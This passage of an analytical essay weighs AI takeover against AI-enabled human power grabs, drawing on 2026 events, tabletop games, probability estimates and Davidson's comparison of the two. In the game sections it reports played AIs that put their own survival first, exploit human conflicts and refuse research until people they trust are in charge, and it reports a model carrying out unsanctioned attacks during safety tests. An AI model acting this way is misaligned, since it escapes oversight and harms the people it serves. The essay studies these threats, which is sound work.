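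The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on its present and future models. The Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Altman complained mildly that the process was not optimal.

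This is the clearest case of state control over more than one company, and unlike in AI 2027, it didn't require a merger. In June 2026, the government needed only a letter to take one company's best models off the market and only a request to delay a competitor's. Both companies kept their own staff, computers and research, so either could still have examined the other's AI, but neither could protect its customers from a government with authority over both.

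The American power to cut off access to American AI gives foreign governments more reason to want an independent supplier. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. Downloadable Chinese models are one way around a cutoff. Consolidating power over American AI may therefore encourage other countries to support more developers.

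### Secret weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its discoveries about cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

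The discoveries that followed were more sensitive because they affected cryptography that people rely on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to Digg's summary (December 2026) of New York Times reporting, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, asked for any further work to be left to a small team coordinating with it.

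*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI do not announce a pause, and they warn that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies did restrict access to their findings, tighten security and strengthen safeguards against their models helping with new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also confirm that they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

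VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves of it. President Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force". The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 has much more control because it commands the leading AI, whereas in 2026 the companies still ran their own models.

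Secrecy has a good justification here, because publishing the methods would help criminals before banks and websites could change their systems. But it also left a few researchers and officials with knowledge that could eventually expose other people's private messages, an ability that would be very useful to someone planning a power grab.

Rivalry provides some protection against this. Once two companies have separately found such weaknesses, neither can assume that it alone can exploit them, and each could warn the public about the other. In this case, they shared their knowledge with the same government and coordinated their announcement. That was probably the responsible choice, but it shows that outsiders can depend on what competitors jointly decide to reveal, even when the competitors remain separate businesses.

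### Talks between the United States and China

In the scenarios, competition with China is often the justification for merging American companies. In autumn 2026 the two governments competed and negotiated at the same time. They held their first dialogue on AI around President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, while Trump publicly rejected restrictions (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the White House, Xi called for keeping AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and the leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

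The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Plan A's deal, by comparison, depends on inspections.

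The talks show two rivals trying to limit a shared danger without giving up their own AI industries. A channel for reporting accidents could keep a malfunction from starting a war. It would do little to stop the American or Chinese government from tightening its control over companies at home, and neither has an obvious reason to raise that subject with the other.

The promise about military decisions is also better suited to preventing AI takeover than a human power grab. If both countries kept it, an AI could not lawfully start an attack by itself. But a president or general could order an obedient robot army to surround the legislature without breaking the promise, because a human would be involved in the decision. The promise would obstruct this only if it required the agreement of several people who were free to refuse.

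## Tabletop exercises and estimates of likelihood

The disputes of 2026 involved real companies and governments but no AI that could take over the world. In a tabletop exercise, people play the companies and governments under rules that include such an AI. The players' choices can show how a race between several developers might go wrong. But the designers' rules also affect the endings, sometimes more than the players' choices do.

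### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, review 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, which represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing the others' choices. It can keep some of these decisions secret. The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

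Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees worry about AI. The others usually had 8 to 12 players, from groups that included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in words how common each development was, but they do not tally how the games ended. A reliable tally would probably be hard to compile now, because the facilitators filled in their record form for only 17 games.

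| Development | How common it was |
|---|---|
| More than one team completes radically transformative AI on the final turn | Often |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Teams agree to slow down or to develop AI jointly | In a few games, and defections were common |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| One side wins a decisive advantage, for example in hacking, before anyone completes the AI | Infrequently |

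The 12 recurring themes they identify include neither AI takeover nor rule by a few people. Nobody plays the AI in this game. Each team that completes an AI rolls dice separately to find out whether its AI is safe, and the story ends badly if any of the AIs is unsafe. If each AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one AI, 64% with two and 51% with three. Every additional developer adds danger under this rule because a safe AI has no way to protect people from an unsafe one, whereas Elara-3 partly protects them in Veld's scenario.

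The players' behaviour is better evidence about racing. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many players knew the dangers well and had spent earlier turns lecturing governments about them. Real executives might be more careful because they would have more to lose than a game, but investors and employees would also press them to go ahead.

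The game is less informative about human power grabs because each team represents a whole company or government, and no player has the separate role of an executive plotting against colleagues. In early trials, the designers included teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it, but dropped them because they rarely affected the outcome. Dropping them simplifies the race between developers, but it also removes most of the people who might resist a usurper, such as judges, journalists and striking workers.

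The games also differ from the written scenarios on consolidation of the AI companies. American players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, the law used to merge the companies in AI 2027 and in both Veld's and Kastner's stories. They usually set up a partnership in which the companies kept the final decision about deploying their AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the companies avoided a government takeover because they had grown so rich and influential by then. But the facilitators had also made nationalisation harder for the American team than for the Chinese team, by requiring extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The difference from the scenarios may therefore come from the facilitators making a different guess about American politics.

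Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this kind of influence. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and wrote up the results. They compared notes throughout, so their impressions are not independent. Most players were from Europe or the United States, so it is hard to interpret the study's finding that China was usually the more responsible government.

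### Games in which someone plays the AI

Kokotajlo and colleagues held roughly 25 exercises while developing AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project now offers on its *About Us* page to run them for other groups. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one with about a dozen players, including the American president, the president's chief of staff and one man who represented all AI safety researchers. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, with AI progressing at the pace in AI 2027.

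Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, making it willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. This settled the most important question about alignment before the players did anything. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could, so a game in which the players contain a misaligned AI may underestimate the AI's abilities.

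Another participant's online account compares two games with different assumptions about governments. In one, the American president was unusually competent and worried about AI, led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, while the United States behaved as the designers expected. China had little to offer the United States, which was already winning, so no pause followed and the AIs won easily.

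The comparison suggests that which government wants a pause may matter more than the number of developers. But the AI's goals also came from a random draw, so two games cannot separate the government's effect from luck. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

In the game that the AIs won, humans at an American AI company also fought each other for power. Who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions suddenly mattered. According to the participant, the AIs used conflicts among humans to get what they wanted. The human contest for command of the AI therefore accompanied AI takeover instead of replacing it.

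Players have reported stranger results from other games. In one, several misaligned AIs refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the Trump administration took over the leading company, and its AI refused to continue research on making AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge. An AI choosing its human rulers isn't clearly either a human power grab or an AI takeover. These are anecdotes from individual players, so they don't show how often the games end in AI takeover, a deal, war or human dictatorship.

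The research organisation RAND runs exercises with a narrower purpose, which is to examine what officials would do in the middle of a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players form a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response for the American government. Another report with the same main title, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers a scenario called Two Moonshots. These exercises help find gaps in a government's preparations, but they don't show who would be in control years later.

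### Named estimates

The AI Futures Project's guesses of 2% to 20% are for the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover happens. The project says the probability would be larger if it included several people seizing power together, but does not say how much larger. It is also unsure whether a group would be more likely to succeed than one person. Fellow conspirators could help get past a company's safeguards, and fewer people would be left to expose the plot. But powerful AI might make human allies unnecessary, and many of today's best-known authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person. The guesses also leave out heads of state, so the chance of any human power grab should be higher.

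Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that people were more likely than not to lose control of AI under the current race. He ranked this as the most worrying of five problems and concentration of power as the second, ahead of a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors. He gave no separate figure for concentration of power.

Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, even from the same person. *The Problem* quotes two by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In one, he called 10% a reasonable number for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Only the first figure has a deadline, which may account for some of the difference. Neither is exactly an estimate of AI takeover, since AI could take control without killing everyone.

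All these estimates are judgments, because there are no past superintelligences to check them against. The AI Futures Project's range covers the opinions of one small team, which also wrote the scenarios and ran many of the games. The estimates are still useful for finding out which beliefs would make human power grabs a greater danger than AI takeover.

### Comparing the two dangers

Let *t* be the probability of AI takeover, and let *h* be the probability of a human power grab if AI takeover does not happen. The overall probability of a human power grab is then

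(1 − *t*) × *h*.

The table applies this to several values of *t*, using the two ends of the AI Futures Project's range for *h*. The values of *t* are illustrations, not official forecasts.

| AI takeover (*t*) | Human power grab if *h* = 2% | Human power grab if *h* = 20% | More likely danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6% | 6% | AI takeover |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | AI takeover |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | Human power grab only if *h* is above about 11% |
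| 1% | 2% | 20% | Human power grab |

A human power grab is more likely than an AI takeover when (1 − *t*) × *h* is greater than *t*, or equivalently when *t* is less than *h*/(1 + *h*). The chance of AI takeover therefore has to be below about 17% if *h* is 20%, and below about 2% if *h* is 2%.

If *t* is 50% or more, a human power grab cannot be more likely than AI takeover, whatever the value of *h*, because at most half of possible futures avoid AI takeover. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view that AIs will more likely than not escape human control should therefore consider AI takeover more likely than a human power grab, even if a dictator were certain to emerge in every other future.

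Disagreement about *t* also affects the comparison more than disagreement about *h* does. Lowering *t* from 70% to 10% triples the overall chance of a human power grab and cuts the chance of AI takeover to a seventh, so the ratio of the first to the second rises 21-fold. Raising *h* from the bottom to the top of the AI Futures Project's range increases the ratio only tenfold.

A person could have a low *t* without being optimistic about alignment, for example because they expect AI to remain too weak to take over the world. But weak AI would also be less help to a usurper, so *h* would fall as well. The belief that humans have replaced AI as the main danger therefore depends largely on optimism about alignment.

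### Why the two numbers move together

The table holds *h* fixed while *t* changes, but whatever changes *t* can also affect *h*. If *t* falls to 10% because alignment turns out to be easy, companies might keep racing with little supervision, and *h* could be as high as 20%. A human power grab would then be more likely than AI takeover, at 18% against 10%. If *t* falls to 10% because governments slow everything down and put inspectors in the companies, *h* might be only 2%. AI takeover would then remain the more likely outcome, at 10% against 1.8%.

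Plan A is meant to work in the second way. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out the plan. If all of that 15% were AI takeover, a human power grab would be more likely than AI takeover only if *h* were above about 18%. The plan's rules on publication and competition are supposed to make *h* much smaller.

Because *h* applies only to futures without AI takeover, the formula leaves out cases in which an executive seizes a country and later loses it to a misaligned AI. Including them would raise the estimate for human power grabs without lowering the estimate for AI takeover. In an online discussion of Forethought's report on coups, one participant argued that a successful coup would be an encouraging sign about alignment, since the AI had been capable of taking over a country and had handed it to the person giving the orders. Another replied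 that the AI might only be using the new ruler temporarily, a possibility that Kastner also raises.

Finally, *h* depends on how close the competition is. The AI Futures Project made its estimate alongside a story in which one company has a commanding lead, and it expects close rivals to make seizing power harder. Suppose *h* is 20% with one clear leader and 5% with several close rivals, and *t* is 10% in both cases. A human power grab is then more likely than AI takeover with one leader (18% against 10%), but less likely with close rivals (4.5% against 10%). This is the opposite of what the replacement claim predicts when developers are added. For the claim to hold in this example, close rivals would also have to reduce the chance of AI takeover to below about 4.8%.

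*h* depends on which rivals are still competing when somebody tries to seize power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with three closely matched American companies, only one is left by November 2027, so an estimate of *h* based on the three competing at the start of the year would be too low.

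## Whether rule by a few humans would be better or worse than AI takeover

Weighing a human power grab against an AI takeover requires judging how bad each would be as well as how likely. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note that Tom Davidson first published in January 2025, compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do the same. Davidson disputes the intuition that any human ruler would be preferable to an AI that nobody wanted in charge.

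### Davidson's case

Davidson first compares how humans and AIs acquire their characters. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness during their lives. AI developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour. They can also watch an AI constantly during training and read some of its reasoning, which no society can do with its members. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than people.

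Davidson also expects people who seize power to be worse than average. They are more likely to have the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might not care whether people suffered, but it would be less likely to hurt them out of spite. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes, for example by mishandling threats. An AI able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make them, though he grants that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well.

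Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than rule by a few humans, but he gives several reasons for doubt. Future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks such as programming and AI research, where the reward depends on success and not on kindness. This could give them drives such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything unnecessary to the task, and an AI with those drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to humans. Human rulers might also improve once in power, because many unpleasant people behave badly to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world would have less reason to.

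Davidson's evidence for AI's good character has become less convincing. Claude Mythos 5 carried out unsanctioned attacks during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which look more like the behavior of the task-driven AI he worried about than of the kind assistant he admired.

### Judging rulers by the fact that they took over

The comparison should be between an AI that took over the world and a human who did, because most AIs and most people never would. Taking over is itself evidence of bad values, and Davidson thinks this evidence may count more heavily against AI. Most people want familiar things such as friendship, games and pleasure, but nobody knows what future AIs will want. If AIs' possible values vary more widely than people's, the worst of them could be worse than the worst human values, even if AIs are better on average.

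An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and a future with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0. Suppose also that nine in ten AIs would produce a future worth 80 and the tenth would produce one worth 0, while nine in ten humans would produce a future worth 60 and the tenth would produce one worth 20.

| Who takes over | Average value under an AI | Average value under a human | Better outcome |
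|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 72 | 56 | AI |
| Only the worst tenth | 0 | 20 | Human |
| Some well-meaning AIs as well, but only the worst humans | 51 | 20 | AI |
| Only the worst tenth, with a fifth of the humans sadistic | 0 | −4 | AI |

The second row is Davidson's argument for worrying more about AI. The third applies his correction to it, which is that whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human control and respects the law, and less on whether its long-term goals are good. A well-meaning AI might take over because it thought it could do more good that way. The third row assumes that a well-meaning AI would seize power 10% of the time and an indifferent one 50% of the time. Well-meaning AIs would then account for 9 of every 14 takeovers, or 64%, and 64% of 80 is about 51.

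In the last row, a fifth of human usurpers are sadists whose rule is worth −100, so the human average falls to 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. These numbers are made up, but modest changes to them reverse the answer, so a general impression that AIs are nicer than people, or the opposite, is not enough to determine whose rule would be better.

### How hard alignment is

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought he was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson answered that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely AI takeover is, whereas he was asking how bad it would be. The commenter replied that it affects both, since the same failure that makes an AI seize power also makes its goals worse.

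This is a good reply. The "nine AIs in ten" in the example is a guess about what training will produce. Another commenter already expects any AI capable of taking over to have more or less random goals, because such an AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were. That commenter would learn almost nothing new about the AI's values from a takeover, so the low score applies from the start. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore have reason to consider AI takeover both less likely and less terrible than pessimists do.

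Davidson also doubts that AIs will want anything truly alien, since humans and AIs seem to divide the world into similar concepts. One critic objected that AIs trained by trial and reward often learn goals their trainers never intended. Someone else pointed out that humans can still understand an unintended goal. The critic agreed, but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, and admitted having no strong evidence for this.

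In his title, Davidson claims only that human takeover "might be" worse, which is weaker than claiming that it is worse in expectation (on average across the possibilities). After reading the note, one commenter thought human takeover was probably better in expectation, with significant uncertainty. The commenter recalled earlier discussions of the question, including at the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which several people had reached the same conclusion for similar reasons. Davidson's own view is stronger than his title, but he holds it tentatively.

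### Whether a human ruler would keep people alive

The most important objection, made by one commenter, is that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. Another commenter replied that we can learn little about this from history, because every ruler so far has relied on other people, and even Hitler needed an inner circle. A dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AIs might do so out of indifference, which is also why people expect a misaligned AI to kill everyone.

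The first commenter answered that most human desires involve other humans. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower in fear needs people to rule over, and might not be satisfied with machines that imitate them. This seems a fair reason to expect some people to survive under a human ruler, but a weaker reason to expect them to live well. Another participant noted that extinction could be preferable to a ruler willing to inflict severe suffering. AI takeover also need not mean extinction. In the Centre for Future Generations' story, the AIs leave enclaves for people.

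These considerations slightly favour human takeover for someone who cares most about humanity's survival, and less so for someone who mainly fears cruelty.

### A dictator as protection against AI

If human takeover were much less bad than AI takeover, a person might welcome it as insurance. Suppose that a human dictator would reduce the future's value by 10%, that AI takeover would eliminate all of it, and that the dictator would prevent AI takeover. Accepting the dictator would then be worthwhile if the chance of AI takeover were otherwise above 10%.

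The argument's weak point is its assumption that the dictator would prevent AI takeover. Kastner warns that a misaligned AI might only be using the dictator. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this resembles how the Spanish conquistadors helped local groups gain power over one another before taking it for themselves. If the dictator in the example had a 30% chance of eventually losing control to AI, the expected value of accepting a dictator would fall from 90% to 63%. Accepting one would then make sense only if the chance of AI takeover without a dictator was above 37%.

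It would also look worse to anyone who doubted that a dictator would preserve 90% of the future's value. In a 2025 interview, AXRP's *46*, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, though he thought extra work on coups might do more good because fewer people were working on them.

### One ruler, a committee or a state

Davidson's argument about dark-triad personalities concerns people who seize power, so it applies less directly to AI 2027's Oversight Committee, whose members get their power by contract and under a statute. They may be ambitious, but they were not selected for their willingness to stage a coup.

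Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that shared power would be better than rule by one person chosen at random. People with different aims can trade. If one cares about the environment and another about what happens to distant stars, both can get nearly everything they want. If either ruled alone, the other's aims might be ignored. Davidson thinks groups also tend to agree on their members' more ethical aims, as countries do when they negotiate international rules.

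Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should share power. One of its ideas is that a larger group is more likely to include someone with rare but valuable moral commitments. The same reasoning applies to whether anyone in power cares about outsiders. If a share *p* of people would care enough about outsiders to act, the chance that *N* randomly chosen rulers include at least one such person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

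| Share of people who would act for outsiders | One ruler | Committee of 10 | Committee of 20 | State with 100 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | Almost 100% |

The last column applies only if the voters actually hold power. If a president and a few advisers make all the decisions, the state offers no better odds than a committee. The other columns assume that rulers differ as much as randomly chosen people do, but Forethought expects people who seize power together to be much more alike. Twenty colleagues who agreed about everything would offer no better odds than one ruler. AI 2027's committee should offer better odds than one ruler, since it combines government officials with executives from rival companies.

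One sympathetic member of a ruling group may not be enough to help the people outside it. In Forethought's model, a lone altruist can achieve a great deal because most other rulers don't care much about distant galaxies and will trade them away for little in return. But the outsiders alive today are on Earth, where the other rulers' interests are strongest. If the group decided by majority vote, a single member who cared about outsiders could be outvoted every time.

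Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains how larger groups might fund shared moral aims even if nobody in them is especially generous. Suppose everyone values a dollar spent on a shared moral aim, such as reducing poverty, at a fraction *m* of a dollar spent on their own private projects. A person acting alone will spend everything on the private projects. But if *N* people agree to contribute a dollar each, each person gets *N* dollars of spending on the shared aim for one dollar of their own, so the deal benefits them all when *N* × *m* is greater than 1. A committee of twenty would make this deal only if its members valued a dollar spent on the shared aim at more than 5% of a dollar spent on their own projects. Forethought finds it plausible that people will value their private projects thousands or millions of times as much as the shared aim, in which case a committee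 of twenty would never fund it but a large democracy could, through taxes.

A democracy might still neglect foreigners. In one of Forethought's examples, people value national glory 80% as much as their favourite private project, and creating pleasure for anyone at all 11% as much. If everyone with power belongs to the same nation, agreeing on national glory will serve them better by their own standards, however many of them there are. The result also depends on people's preferences, and under some plausible assumptions, spreading power more widely would reduce spending on shared aims.

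A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* is less worried about rule by a few humans. People benefit less and less from additional wealth for their own use, so a ruler with whole galaxies to spend would have plenty left for others. But in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, someone observed that rich people generally keep wanting more and share little of it with strangers. A ruler might also want to fill a galaxy with copies of himself.

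### Getting the power back

Some participants in that discussion thought a human dictatorship would be easier to recover from than an AI takeover, because a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. Davidson replied that such a ruler would ask a superintelligence how to secure his power. The commenter agreed and added that the AI might make the ruler immortal, but still thought a person would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence.

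Forethought worries that a sole ruler would be surrounded by yes-men and flattering AIs, and thinks most of the improvement in rulers' moral thinking would come from going from one ruler to tens or hundreds. A committee could provide some of this benefit if its members disagreed and talked to one another. Its divisions might also lead it to give up power, a hope expressed in AI 2027's appendix. But if changing the AIs' instructions required unanimous consent, one member could block the return of power to the public.

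A democratic state offers the best chance of reversing a bad decision because people can replace their leaders through elections and courts. This depends on those institutions still working once AI has replaced most people's labour. Even if they do, a majority could permanently outlaw things that a minority valued. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists this danger alongside concentrated power as an obstacle to compromise. Foreigners would have no vote, and other governments might not be able to help them. Davidson points out that foreign governments usually object to a coup and impose sanctions but rarely manage to restore democracy, even in weak countries.

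Adding rulers also has a drawback, because one of them might be reckless or destructive. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would destroy a great deal of value if they could. On that guess, a committee of twenty would have at most about a 0.2% chance of including such a person. Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that anyone could do so much damage alone. In its models, the best number of rulers is between 10,000 and a million, and it suspects that the true number is higher still. These figures rest on very uncertain guesses, but they suggest that a committee of twenty is more like a dictatorship than a democracy.

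### Comfort without self-government

Most people live very well under the committee in AI 2027, but Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that this would not make such an arrangement acceptable. The post discusses a suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI systems with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. It compares those systems to parents who look after their children and decide when to reward or punish them, and considers this close to a benevolent dictatorship. It opposes a monopoly on intelligence by any single entity, whether a government, a safety-conscious company or an aligned AI, and says a model's good personality is "never a substitute for our democratic process".

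Part of the objection is practical, like Hadshar's worry about people who live on handouts. But self-government may also matter for its own sake. When 80,000 Hours asked Davidson whether a small group seizing power would be so bad, he called it illegitimate and unjust before mentioning its effects. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar admits that her own strongest reasons are "very woolly". Extreme concentration sounds bad to her, and she dislikes the idea of a universe with one dominant actor.

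Hadshar also reports that some people see little point in distinguishing human takeover from AI takeover, because they think most of the future's value is lost either way. This view is reasonable if self-government matters most, since nearly everyone loses their say in both cases. It is less convincing if people would survive one outcome but not the other.

Windows on Theory accepts that AI is dangerous but warns against using the danger to justify central control. It cites Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorism in the years before Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Both threats were real, but in its view they did not justify the loss of freedom. The comparison is weaker for anyone who thinks AI takeover is likely, because neither spies nor terrorists were about to take control of the world. They might accept rule by a committee for a few years if it would then step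 down. Windows on Theory doubts that centralised means would lead to a decentralised future, and compares them to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.
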